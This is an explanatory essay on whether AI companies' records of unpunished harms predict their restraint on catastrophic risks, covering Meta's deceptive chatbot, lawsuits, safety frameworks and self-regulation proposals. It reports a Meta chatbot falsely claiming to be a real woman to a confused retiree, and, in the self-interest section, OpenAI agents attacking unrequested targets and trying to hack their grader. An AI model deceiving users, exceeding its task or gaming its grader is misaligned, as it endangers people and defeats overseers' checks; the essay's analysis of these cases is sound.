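# Does a Record of Unanswered AI Harms Predict Whether Companies Will Restrain Themselves on Catastrophic Risks?

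## What the question asks and how a record can count as evidence

Self-regulation means rules that a company or an industry writes and enforces itself. AI companies rely on it for much of their safety work, including their plans for the worst dangers, such as an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, cripples a power grid or escapes human control. They ask governments and the public to trust them, at least in part, to hold back if those dangers come close. Critics reply that these companies already sell products that hurt people and have faced few consequences, so nobody should expect them to be more careful when the potential harm is greater.

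The critics argue from small harms because there is no AI catastrophe to cite, and a record of lesser harms is at least evidence that exists now. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a legislative hearing, contrasts the common harms of automated decision systems, such as biased hiring tools, with the risks of the most advanced models. In May 2025 the committee called those risks "for the moment, speculative and remote", though possibly catastrophic. It took the term "evidence dilemma" from an international expert report. The dilemma is that precautions based on thin evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for proof may leave a society unprepared if AI abilities increase suddenly.

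Meta, which owns Facebook, is an example of both sides of the dispute. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had suffered a stroke and bouts of confusion, hurried out to catch a train to New York. He was going to meet a chatbot, created by Meta, that had assured him on Facebook Messenger that it was a real woman. He fell on the way and died three days later. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reported for Reuters that Meta declined to comment on the death, and news outlets have reported no lawsuit, penalty or settlement over it.

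A year later, in April 2026, Meta published *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced a new version of its policy on extreme dangers. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises to keep developing a model that reaches the "critical" level of risk "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels". Meta's own officers assign the level. The dispute is over how much a death like Wongbandue's should lower anyone's trust in such a promise.

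### The terms of the dispute

An unanswered harm is a harm linked to a company's product or conduct for which the company has faced no penalty, court judgment, settlement or binding order. A harm can be linked to a company without the company being legally at fault. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot to In-Person Meeting* (2025) classes the death as an incident on the ground that the chatbot's deception led directly to it. A court might examine the causes more closely, including the man's frailty and a fall in the dark.

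The label "unanswered" applies to a particular harm, not to Meta's whole history. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims that Facebook and Instagram had harmed and addicted children (Deese, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*). AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the possible total at about $18 billion once a separate agreement with Texas is included. That settlement does not answer the death of a 76-year-old man, but it shows that Meta does sometimes pay for alleged harms. The label also holds only as of a given date. A harm that has cost a company nothing so far may cost it a great deal later, and a harm that is the subject of a pending lawsuit remains unanswered until there is a judgment or settlement.

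Accountability here means that someone outside the company makes it explain a harm and face consequences for it. Companies often use the word differently. Meta, for example, uses the heading "Accountability" for a description of its managers' duties, its internal reviews and its board's oversight. These arrangements may well prevent harm, but they don't give anyone outside the company the power to make it answer for the harm they fail to prevent.

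Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, crippled infrastructure or lasting loss of control over AI systems. Definitions set different thresholds. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage as a "critical harm", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Meta's framework covers an outcome only if it meets four conditions: it has a plausible causal path, its effects would be devastating on a large scale, nobody could bring it about today without general-purpose AI, and the damage would be immediate or beyond remedy. The framework excludes harms that build up gradually, even very large ones, and Meta assigns them to other internal processes.

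A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Examples include Meta's framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the committee listed under "voluntary efforts". A company gives up little by writing such a policy. The prediction in dispute is about voluntary restraint, which means giving up a gain, such as an early release or a training run, to lower a risk when no law or order requires it. Delaying a model because a regulator said to doesn't count as voluntary restraint, and neither does canceling a model the company could not have sold, since it gives up nothing.

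### From conduct to the company, from impunity to the setting

Distrust of self-regulation predates the chatbot deaths. In *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023), the research institute Data & Society opposed further self-regulation and asked for enforceable public rules instead. It even criticised that year's open letter urging companies to pause work on more powerful systems, because the letter left the industry to set its own benchmarks. By September 2025, lawyers and civil society groups were telling Fortune (2025) that AI companies should not police themselves on the safety of children and teenagers. That month, Robbie Torney told senators on behalf of the advocacy group Common Sense Media that "voluntary industry commitments" would not solve the problem (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025).

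Torney and the lawyers were talking about products already in use. Extending their distrust to catastrophic risk requires a further inference, which people make in two different ways, usually without distinguishing them.

The inference from conduct is that a company that neglected one harm will neglect another. It depends on something stable inside the firm, such as its executives, its habits or its ranking of growth above caution, that would shape both decisions. An accident that no careful firm could have foreseen is therefore weak evidence, while a harm that resulted from the company's choices is stronger evidence. Horwitz found signs of such choices at Meta. The company's internal standards for its chatbots ran to more than 200 pages but did not restrict bots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. Two people familiar with internal meetings said that Mark Zuckerberg,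 the chief executive, had scolded product managers for rolling out digital companions too cautiously. Whether anyone later fined Meta has no bearing on this inference, since legal outcomes do not reliably show how careful a company was.

The inference from impunity is about the courts, regulators, lawmakers and customers around a company. It assumes that because they did not penalize the company for a small harm, they would not penalize it for running a catastrophic risk either. The inference doesn't depend on the character of the people running the company, so a new law, a better-funded regulator or a single large court award could quickly invalidate it, even if the same people stayed in charge.

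Evidence about a company's character and evidence about its setting can point in opposite directions. If regulators promptly fine a reckless company after every injury, its conduct is alarming, but its setting gives it a reason to change. A conscientious company might face no lawsuit after its product injures someone despite real precautions. That company's conduct is reassuring, but the lack of consequences is a worrying sign of what less scrupulous competitors could get away with. Doubts about one company's character call for new management, or for customers and governments to take their business elsewhere, whereas doubts about the setting call for changes in law and enforcement that would bind every company in the field.

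In practice, a company's conduct is hard to separate from the setting in which it operates, because companies help to shape that setting. Horwitz noted that Meta supported federal legislation that would have barred states from regulating AI, a measure that failed in Congress. If such lobbying succeeds, the company's own conduct becomes part of the reason that later harms go unanswered.

### Safer than its rivals, or safe enough

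People who ask whether a company is trustworthy may also mean different things. An engineer choosing an employer, or a ministry choosing a supplier, wants to know which company is safer than its rivals. A legislator deciding whether to let the industry manage catastrophic risk itself wants to know whether any company is safe enough. Knowing which company is safest may not help the legislator, because even that company might not be safe enough.

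Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that any superintelligent AI built with present methods would end in catastrophe. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they cite the lack of competence and seriousness they see in AI companies today as evidence that a fatal blunder is likely later. They grant that many people regard Anthropic as a leader on safety, but conclude that "The more cautious companies today are still reckless." Someone who thinks the danger is smaller could accept their ranking of the companies and reject that verdict, because whether a company is reckless depends on how much care the danger demands as well as how much care the company takes.

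The absolute question is also harder to answer yes to when several companies can each cause a disaster. If, for illustration, five companies could build a dangerous system and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five held back would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Competition would probably make their choices depend on each other, since a company that sees a rival press ahead has more reason to follow. Even a reliable finding that one company is admirable is therefore only weak evidence that self-regulation would work.

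### How far a record should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes it possible to say how much a record matters. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true set against the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

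Suppose we start with a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that a company would hold back from a dangerous step even if doing so hurt its own interests. We then learn that the company has unanswered harms on its record. If 60% of the companies that would hold back have such a record, and 80% of the companies that would not, the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 80, or 0.75. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives 0.75 to 1, or 3 to 4, so the chance of restraint falls from 50% to 3 in 7, about 43%. The percentages here and in the table are invented to show the arithmetic.

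| Companies that would hold back: share with unanswered harms | Companies that would not: share with unanswered harms | Likelihood ratio | Chance of restraint if the company has such a record | Chance of restraint if its record is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 43% | 67% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 20% | 80% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 49% | 67% |

In the middle row, unanswered harms are rare among companies capable of restraint, so a bad record counts heavily against a company. In the bottom row, nearly every company has a bad record, so finding one at a particular company changes the estimate by only about one percentage point. A clean record there would still be evidence in a company's favor, but hardly any company has one.

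The bottom row may be the realistic one for large AI companies. A firm whose products reach billions of people will be linked to some deaths and injuries even if it takes care, and many of those harms will never reach a court. To tell such companies apart, an observer needs a more specific record than "has unanswered harms", one that shows what the company knew beforehand, how quickly it acted afterwards, and what it gave up to put things right. In the Meta case, the most informative fact may be that four months after the death, a test by Horwitz found the company's chatbots still insisting that they were real and suggesting meetings in person. If careful companies seldom leave a known danger unfixed for that long, the likelihood ratio for that fact is well below the ratio for the death alone.

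It is easy to forget that the result of this arithmetic depends on the starting point. Someone who starts by giving the company only a 10% chance of restraint, and applies the same ratio of 0.75, ends near 8%, so two people can agree entirely about the record and still disagree about the company. It is also easy to count the same evidence several times. Two independent harms with a ratio of 0.75 each give a combined ratio of about 0.56, which lowers a 50% chance to 36%. But ten injuries that all stem from one design decision are close to a single piece of evidence about how the company decides, however much suffering they add.

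A record that every company shares barely distinguishes one company from another, but it can be strong evidence about the setting they operate in. Consider the claim that courts, regulators or lawmakers would impose a heavy penalty on a company that gambled with catastrophe. Suppose this claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and that harms would go unanswered across a whole industry in 30% of the settings where it is true and 90% of those where it is false. The likelihood ratio is then one third, and a record of unanswered harms lowers the chance that anyone would impose the penalty to 25%. How much that lowers the chance of restraint depends on whether companies hold back mainly because they fear such a penalty or for reasons of their own.

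## The case that companies which escape blame will not restrain themselves

On a pessimistic view of self-regulation, technology companies rarely restrain themselves unless recklessness would cost them money. If so, a long run of harms that cost them little predicts how they will treat larger dangers. In *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, makes this inference explicitly. After recalling the industry's data breaches and election disinformation, it asks whether we can "really expect them to suddenly become responsible stakeholders" of so powerful a technology.

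### A list of broken promises

In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, invited the heads of large technology companies to a closed-door forum on AI. The day before the forum, the campaign group Accountable Tech published *The need for increased scrutiny ahead of Senate’s first AI Insight Forum* (2023), which listed promises that, in its judgment, Google, Facebook and OpenAI had broken.

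Facebook promised to protect elections after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of its users. According to Accountable Tech, Facebook later cut its election integrity teams by 80% and blocked researchers' access to important data. In the weeks before the attack on the Capitol, it also left up 650,000 posts that questioned the legitimacy of the 2020 presidential election. Google promised in 2022 to delete its records of users' visits to sensitive places such as fertility centers, but Accountable Tech's research found that the company still stored data on short trips to abortion clinics. OpenAI prohibited users from generating political messages aimed at particular groups of voters, but The Washington Post found that the company had failed to enforce this rule for months.

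The YouTube case is the most awkward for the companies. In 2019 YouTube faced a $170 million fine for illegally collecting children's data, and it agreed to stop selling personalized ads on children's videos. Four years later, researchers found evidence that Google, which owns YouTube, was still targeting children. Google replied that running ads for adults on children's videos was useful because parents might be watching.

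A list like this proves that companies break promises, but it can't show how often. Accountable Tech went looking for broken promises, and a company that had kept 95 out of 100 could still have supplied five entries. Not all the harms on the list went unanswered, either. Regulators penalized YouTube, but if the researchers were right about what followed, the penalty was too small to matter. The Digital Citizens Alliance, another campaign group, compared the fines on social media companies to giving a multi-millionaire a $75 speeding ticket.

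### How impunity is supposed to carry over

Tom Wheeler is a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies in the United States. In *Governing the AI transition* (2026), written for Brookings, a Washington research institute, he compared online platforms to factories that leave the public to clean up their pollution. The platforms kept their profits while everyone else bore the loss of privacy, the misinformation and the effects on children. Wheeler holds that many of the same companies now behave this way in AI. They developed AI because their advertising business depended on predicting what users would click, and the profits from that business paid for the research. Some of the newer AI companies' funding also comes from established technology companies. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested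 in Anthropic.

Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, went further in *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), also for Brookings. They called the harms of the platform era "business decisions" rather than accidents of technology. If they are right, the platforms' record is stronger evidence about whether companies will restrain themselves on catastrophic risks.

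Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, puts more weight on how companies earn money than on who they are. Harris (2024), in *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media*, quoted the investor Charlie Munger: "Show me the incentive and I'll show you the outcome." Social media companies earned money by holding attention, so they designed their products to hold it, whatever the effect on users. In generative AI, he most fears the pressure to be first to market, which he thinks already leads companies to release unreliable and insecure products despite warnings from their own employees.

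Suppose a company would gain $50 million by releasing a product early, but would face a 5% chance of a $200 million fine for doing so. The figures here and in the examples below are invented.

expected penalty = chance of a fine × size of the fine = 0.05 × $200 million = $10 million

On average, the early release still leaves the company $40 million better off. To make it unprofitable, a regulator would have to raise the chance of a fine above 25%, or the fine above $1 billion. The losses of people hurt by the product affect this calculation only through the fine.

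A company's managers have to estimate the chance of a fine, partly from what has happened before, so each unpunished harm could lower the penalty they expect for the next one. Suppose they start with an estimate of 10%, held about as firmly as if they had seen one fine in ten cases. If the fine would be $200 million, their expected penalty is $20 million. After ten more harms without a fine, the record is one fine in twenty cases, and the expected penalty falls to $10 million. After another twenty, it falls to $5 million.

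By the same arithmetic, a single fine can sharply raise the penalty that managers expect, though the pessimists mention this less often. If those managers had seen one fine in twenty cases and the next case also ended in a fine, their count would be two in twenty-one, and the expected penalty would rise from $10 million to about $19 million. That one fine would undo nearly all the effect of ten unpunished cases. Anyone who believes that impunity makes companies careless should also expect a few large penalties to quickly make them more careful.

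Habits and staffing might make companies slower to learn that lesson. If caution saves a company nothing, the employees whose job is to urge caution look like a needless expense. Besides the cuts to Facebook's election staff, Accountable Tech said the company had "decimated" its "Responsible Innovation" team, which dealt with concerns about its products. A company that has let such people go can't replace them quickly when a greater danger appears, and those who stay have seen colleagues who objected lose their jobs. Neglect could therefore outlast the weak penalties that first encouraged it. The evidence for this is thin, though, because a company that lays off a team may have moved the work elsewhere. Studies of repeat offending are a better test.

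### Accountability now or accountability later

Companies often answer such criticism by asking for regulation of the most powerful future systems. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, sees this as a way to delay accountability. She told The Verge that industry figures "position accountability right out into the future" by talking about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system smarter than humans at a wide range of tasks. She was also suspicious of licensing, because a company could get its license, declare that it knew the harms and carry on as before, without facing real liability when its systems went wrong.

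West's evidence was the wording of the companies' own proposals. In an August 2023 interview, republished by the AI Now Institute, she observed that OpenAI always qualified its calls for regulation. It wanted rules for artificial general intelligence, or for models above a particular threshold, and those rules would not have covered anything it was already selling.

AI companies still qualify their support for regulation. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) set out Google's plan for an industry-backed body, under federal oversight, to set safety standards for the most advanced models. For widely used AI products, Google proposed adapting existing laws. A critic writing for Tech Policy Press objected that the company was "helping define what counts as an AI problem". *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) announced that OpenAI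 was pushing for mandatory national safety rules, but wanted them to be "capability-based", meaning that they would depend on what a model can do.

West's charge may well be fair, but it is in tension with the prediction that companies will neglect catastrophic risks because they neglected ordinary harms. Mandatory rules on dangerous abilities would do little for a teenager whom a chatbot has hurt, but they are the rules that would bind a company on catastrophic risk. A company that resists accountability for its present products while accepting it for future ones is treating the two kinds of harm differently, so its record on ordinary harms is a poorer guide to its conduct on catastrophic risks. The pessimists' best reply is that a company gives up nothing by supporting a rule until a legislature writes it. Harris complained that chief executives' friendly statements about regulation "are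 routinely followed by intense, well-funded lobbying efforts" that help to produce gridlock.

West's institute had already offered an alternative to trust in August 2023, when it joined Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in publishing Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023). The framework noted that industry leaders were warning of human extinction while lobbying in private against accountability and releasing ever more powerful systems. It argued that with stakes that high, "blind trust in their benevolence is not an option", and proposed three principles.

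1. Governments should start by vigorously enforcing the laws they already have, including those on discrimination, consumer protection and competition.
2. New rules should be simple, firm prohibitions that officials can easily administer. The groups wanted outright bans on predictive policing and on AI that claims to read people's emotions, for example, and they distrusted any system that relied mainly on audits, above all companies' audits of themselves.
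3. Companies should have to prove, at each stage from development to use, that their systems are not harmful.

Under the first principle, the groups praised orders by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that forced companies to delete algorithms they had trained on improperly obtained data. This remedy fits the expected-penalty sum especially well because it reduces the $50 million gain itself, so it can deter a company even where a fine would be too small. Lina Khan, who chaired the commission under President Biden, still argued for the first principle three years later. In *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026), she told NPR about an article in which she urged the government to use existing laws against the AI giants.

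Accountable Tech and its partners used drug approval as a guide for their third principle. A drug company tests a compound on animals, applies for permission to try it on people and then runs three phases of clinical trials before it can ask to sell the drug. About one in ten drugs that enter trials wins approval. The groups added that they were not necessarily calling for an equivalent agency for AI, where rules would have to change faster.

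There is reason to put the burden of proof on companies even if they are trustworthy. Regulators require trials from all drug makers because even an honest company can be wrong about its own drug. A legislator could dismiss the whole list of broken promises and still adopt the third principle, because nobody yet knows how to tell from a company's assurances whether a new model is safe.

### Social media as a forecast

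The pessimists rely on social media more than on any other precedent. Harris describes it as humanity's first large-scale contact with AI, since algorithms chose which posts and videos each person saw. Governments waited to see what would happen, and he says the result was addiction, polarization and a mental health crisis among the young. A former Twitter and Meta employee, who had led teams dealing with governments around the world, recalled in Fortune (2025) that attempts at regulation came too late, when the platforms were already "too big, too embedded, too essential".

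Much of the harm Harris describes is spread so thinly over many people and years that it is hard to trace to one company. Meta has used that difficulty in its defense, arguing that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". For years such arguments helped keep the platforms' costs low.

Two juries rejected the companies' defenses in March 2026. On March 24 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube to blame for the depression and anxiety of a young woman who had used their services compulsively as a small child. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the total to Meta, according to Michigan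 Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million in* (2026). One juror said afterwards that they had wanted the companies to feel it.

Six million dollars is trivial for either company, but thousands of similar lawsuits were pending, and Newsday (2026) reported that the verdict could influence them. A thousand awards of that size would total $6 billion. In June the judge refused to set the verdict aside (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and in July both companies challenged it again (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*). In August Meta agreed to its settlement of up to $17.1 billion with 29 states.

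By late 2026, social media companies had not escaped blame for harming children, so their record is now a precedent only for delay. The plaintiff in Los Angeles was 20 years old when she won, and the decisions that hurt her dated from her childhood. A distant penalty weighs less on a decision than a prompt one. If a company discounts future money at 10% a year, roughly as investors often do, a $200 million fine due in ten years counts as about $77 million today. With a 5% chance of the fine, the expected penalty drops from $10 million to under $4 million. A late penalty can still compensate a living plaintiff and force changes to a product, but it would be of little use after a disaster that killed a great many people.

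Khan and Wheeler think governments are again waiting to act, this time on AI. By early October 2026, leaders of AI companies had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Khan dismissed it, saying that "Self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure" (ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026)). In September, Wheeler had argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI labs needed to make decisions with the public interest in mind. In October, he complained in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that President Trump's accord with the industry left the companies free to define their own oversight.

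### The gap between privacy and disaster

Khan's "proven failure" is a reasonable description of how the platforms treated children's data, but a much bolder claim about catastrophic risk. The failures that Accountable Tech listed concern privacy, elections and the welfare of children, and in none of them did a company knowingly risk mass deaths. Wheeler's comparison with polluters also depends on the company keeping the gain while other people bear the loss. That was true of targeted advertising but might not be true of a disaster that also ruined the company.

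The list has even less to do with several of the companies now building the most advanced models. Another of Accountable Tech's examples is Google's collection of data from private wifi networks for its Street View maps between 2007 and 2010, but OpenAI did not exist until 2015. Anthropic was founded in 2021, after Facebook had made and, by Accountable Tech's account, broken its promises about the 2020 election. Those episodes can't have formed habits at a company that did not yet exist. OpenAI's lapse over political messages does involve one of these companies, but a few months of poor enforcement at a young company is slight evidence about how it would handle a dangerous model. Harms from AI products since 2023 are a more direct record.

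For the newer companies, the pessimists have to argue from the platforms' impunity. The newcomers watched the platforms grow rich with little penalty, and they compete in the same markets. In a 2024 Brookings article, Wheeler and Blair Levin warned that without enforceable safety standards, some companies would cut corners in a "race to the bottom" and leave society with the consequences. That is a plausible account of how competition affects even well-meaning managers. But it depends on the conditions companies operate in, and by 2026 those had changed from when the platforms were growing.

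Officials also seem to react faster to severe dangers than they did to harm spread across millions of teenagers. The Trump administration publicly opposed anything like a drug regulator for AI, but fears of cyberattacks led it to improvise regulation twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Axios also found that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside scrutiny of the most advanced models before release, a break with the industry's older practice of self-reporting. Harris's warning about lobbying applies to them as much as to anyone. Readers can test it by comparing what each company says about testing in general with what its lobbyists ask for once there is a bill to amend.

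## The case that catastrophic risk is different

A defender of the AI companies can accept Accountable Tech's list of broken promises and still reject the prediction that pessimists base on it. An AI disaster, unlike a privacy breach, might ruin the company that caused it, and some company leaders say they have worked for years to prevent one. On this view, how a company handles privacy complaints is weak evidence of how it would handle a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

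Company leaders have published parts of this case, usually to win support for new rules rather than to answer critics of their record. The full case therefore has to be partly reconstructed.

### A disaster would hurt the company too

If an AI system escaped human control and crippled power grids or killed people in large numbers, the company's executives and engineers would have to live through it, and its owners could lose everything they had invested. In the pessimists' calculation, a company gained $50 million by releasing a product early and risked only a fine. Suppose instead, again with invented figures, that the company is worth $100 billion and a disaster would destroy it.

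break-even chance of disaster = gain from early release ÷ value of the company = $50 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.05%

Even a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster would cost this company $100 million on average, twice what it stood to gain. Self-interest would hold it back even without a regulator. A disaster at one company could also frighten the other companies' customers and lead to hostile laws for the whole industry, as chemical makers found after the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984. Each company therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful.

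This argument is a reconstruction, though *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comes close to part of it. Amodei was writing about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He granted that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he thought a more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He urged every leading AI company to act as if the incident had been its own, but he presented this as a duty rather than a matter of self-interest.

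The weak point in this calculation is the $50 million, because the leading AI companies stand to gain far more. The potential gain also grows with the power of the models, so competitive pressure is strongest where the danger is greatest. Dave Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Quartz noted that Amodei himself had called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap". If beating its rivals to the next model were worth $20 billion to the company in the example, the break-even chance of disaster would rise from 0.05% to 20%.

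The company also can't lose more than it owns, however many people die, and some catastrophes might cost it much less. If terrorists in a distant city used a chatbot's advice to spread a disease, investigators might never trace the advice to the company. The argument is more convincing for a loss of control over AI systems, which could harm everyone, than for misuse by a customer.

### The law may be unsettled

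Courts and regulators sometimes impose no penalty because people disagree about whether anyone did wrong. This argument is also a reconstruction, but it fits many complaints against AI companies. A company that trains a model on copyrighted books may sincerely believe the law permits it, while the books' authors sincerely believe it doesn't. If two groups of job applicants have different scores, a hiring tool can't both select equal shares of each group and hold them to the same cut-off score. Whichever the company chooses, someone can reasonably call the tool biased.

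Offensive AI output raises a dispute about values and, in the United States, a constitutional one as well. Juan Londoño, a technology policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that officials' power to punish the leading AI companies had few clear limits, which put constitutionally protected expression at risk. If he is right, officials might sometimes penalise a company more because they dislike its output than because it was careless.

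When the law is unsettled, careful and careless companies equally go unpunished for the harms they cause. A careful company is then about as likely as a careless one to have an unanswered harm on its record (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so such a harm should hardly change anyone's opinion of the company.

That is a good reason to discount part of the record, but it weakens only the inference from conduct. The inference from impunity is about what courts and regulators would do, and they do so little partly because the law is unsettled. The law has even less to go on with catastrophic risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei recalled that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form those risks would take. He feared that early legislation would create "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and miss the most important dangers. His caution was reasonable, but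 it also meant that a company tempted to gamble in those years had few specific rules to fear.

Lina Khan argues that officials could enforce existing law much harder, a point that Karpf takes up. Where she is right, harms go unanswered because officials make too little effort, not because of the law itself.

The argument also applies only to harms that people actually dispute. Lawyers could argue over what caused Thongbue Wongbandue's death, but few people would defend a chatbot that assures a confused man that it is a real woman. A fair assessment of a company's record would exclude the copyright cases and include a case like his.

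### Founders and staff who fear catastrophe

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company whose founders had catastrophic risk in mind from the start. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he was working on AI's dangers by 2016, and that he and his colleagues founded the company believing that careful developers could make the whole industry safer. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and people take jobs there because of it, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

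He also says that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Any such sacrifice would be voluntary restraint in the strict sense if no law required it. If his claim is accurate, these sacrifices are far better evidence about Anthropic's future conduct than anything Facebook did about elections.

Employees may also restrain their leaders. *Pacing the Frontier* (GitHub user akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of people at leading AI companies who had signed a public statement of the same name by late July 2026. Of the 1,134 signatories, 867 gave their names. Signing a statement is a much smaller step than resigning, and the list does not show what the other employees thought. Still, engineers with rare skills can easily find other work, so a company has reason to worry about losing hundreds of them.

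Karpf is a useful critic because he accepts that Amodei is sincere. "I believe he has a conscience," Karpf writes, but he thinks Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf compares him to the effective altruism movement, which set out to do the most good with its money and, in Karpf's telling, ended up buying itself a castle. Good intentions can fade without anybody deciding to abandon them. A company that goes public gains shareholders who want a return, and as it grows it hires people who come for the pay.

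Outsiders would also find it hard to tell when the founders' motives had stopped restraining them. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but only the people with the most to lose from stopping can decide that this condition has been met. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee in June 2025 that the company "retains full autonomy over when and whether to release AI systems" under its voluntary testing partnership with the government. Under such an arrangement, the public's protection depends heavily on the character of the people in charge.

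### Sincere people in a race

Even leaders whose fear of catastrophe never fades may decide to press ahead. Suppose a chief executive believes that her own company's next model carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, and that a less careful rival's version would carry 10%. If she stands aside and the rival goes ahead, the danger doubles. Standing aside helps only if it might persuade the rival to stop too. If *p* is the chance that it would, then

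danger if she stands aside = (1 − *p*) × 10%

This is lower than 5% only when *p* is above 50%. If she thinks her example probably won't stop the rival, caring more about catastrophe gives her a stronger reason to continue. The rival's chief executive may well believe that his company is the careful one and reach the same conclusion.

Amodei says that the Race to the Top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic likewise holds that democracies must lead in developing AI. They may be right about what a dictatorship would do with the technology, but the belief that democracies must lead gives a company a principled reason to continue when its safety framework might require it to stop. Even strong evidence of its leaders' good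 character would not remove that reason.

### The largest danger first

A company that neglects small harms might be putting its effort where it matters most. Suppose a safety team can either fix a fault that kills 100 people a year or remove a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million. Removing the risk of disaster would prevent an average of 10,000 deaths a year, so the team should do that first. Someone who counts only the injuries that have already happened would mistake this sound decision for indifference.

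Company leaders make a version of this argument about regulation. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model's release, but only over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he explained that he favors such narrow rules because regulation can destroy economic value and often backfires. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that none of the leading chief executives was calling for a broad crackdown. This report extends the argument from narrow rules to the claim that a company may neglect lesser harms in the meantime. Amodei does not make that claim, and his June essay also dealt at length with lost jobs and threats to civil liberties.

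Some researchers who study catastrophic risk resist that step. In 2023, governments issued the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the dangers of advanced AI. *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, welcomed the agreement but warned that attention to emerging risks "must not detract from the crucial work of addressing these concrete harms".

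Putting the largest danger first makes sense when a team can't also work on smaller ones, but a company that spends billions of dollars on computing power can usually afford a second safety team. Many fixes also cost little. Meta could have forbidden its chatbots to claim to be human by adding a sentence to a 200-page rulebook. A shortage of attention doesn't explain an omission like that, and a company that says it was busy with catastrophic risk should be able to show that work.

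### Holding back together

If competition keeps companies from acting on good intentions, they might restrain themselves more easily as a group. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body to make that possible, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe FINRA as a self-regulator that oversees American stockbrokers, who pay for it, under the supervision of a federal agency.

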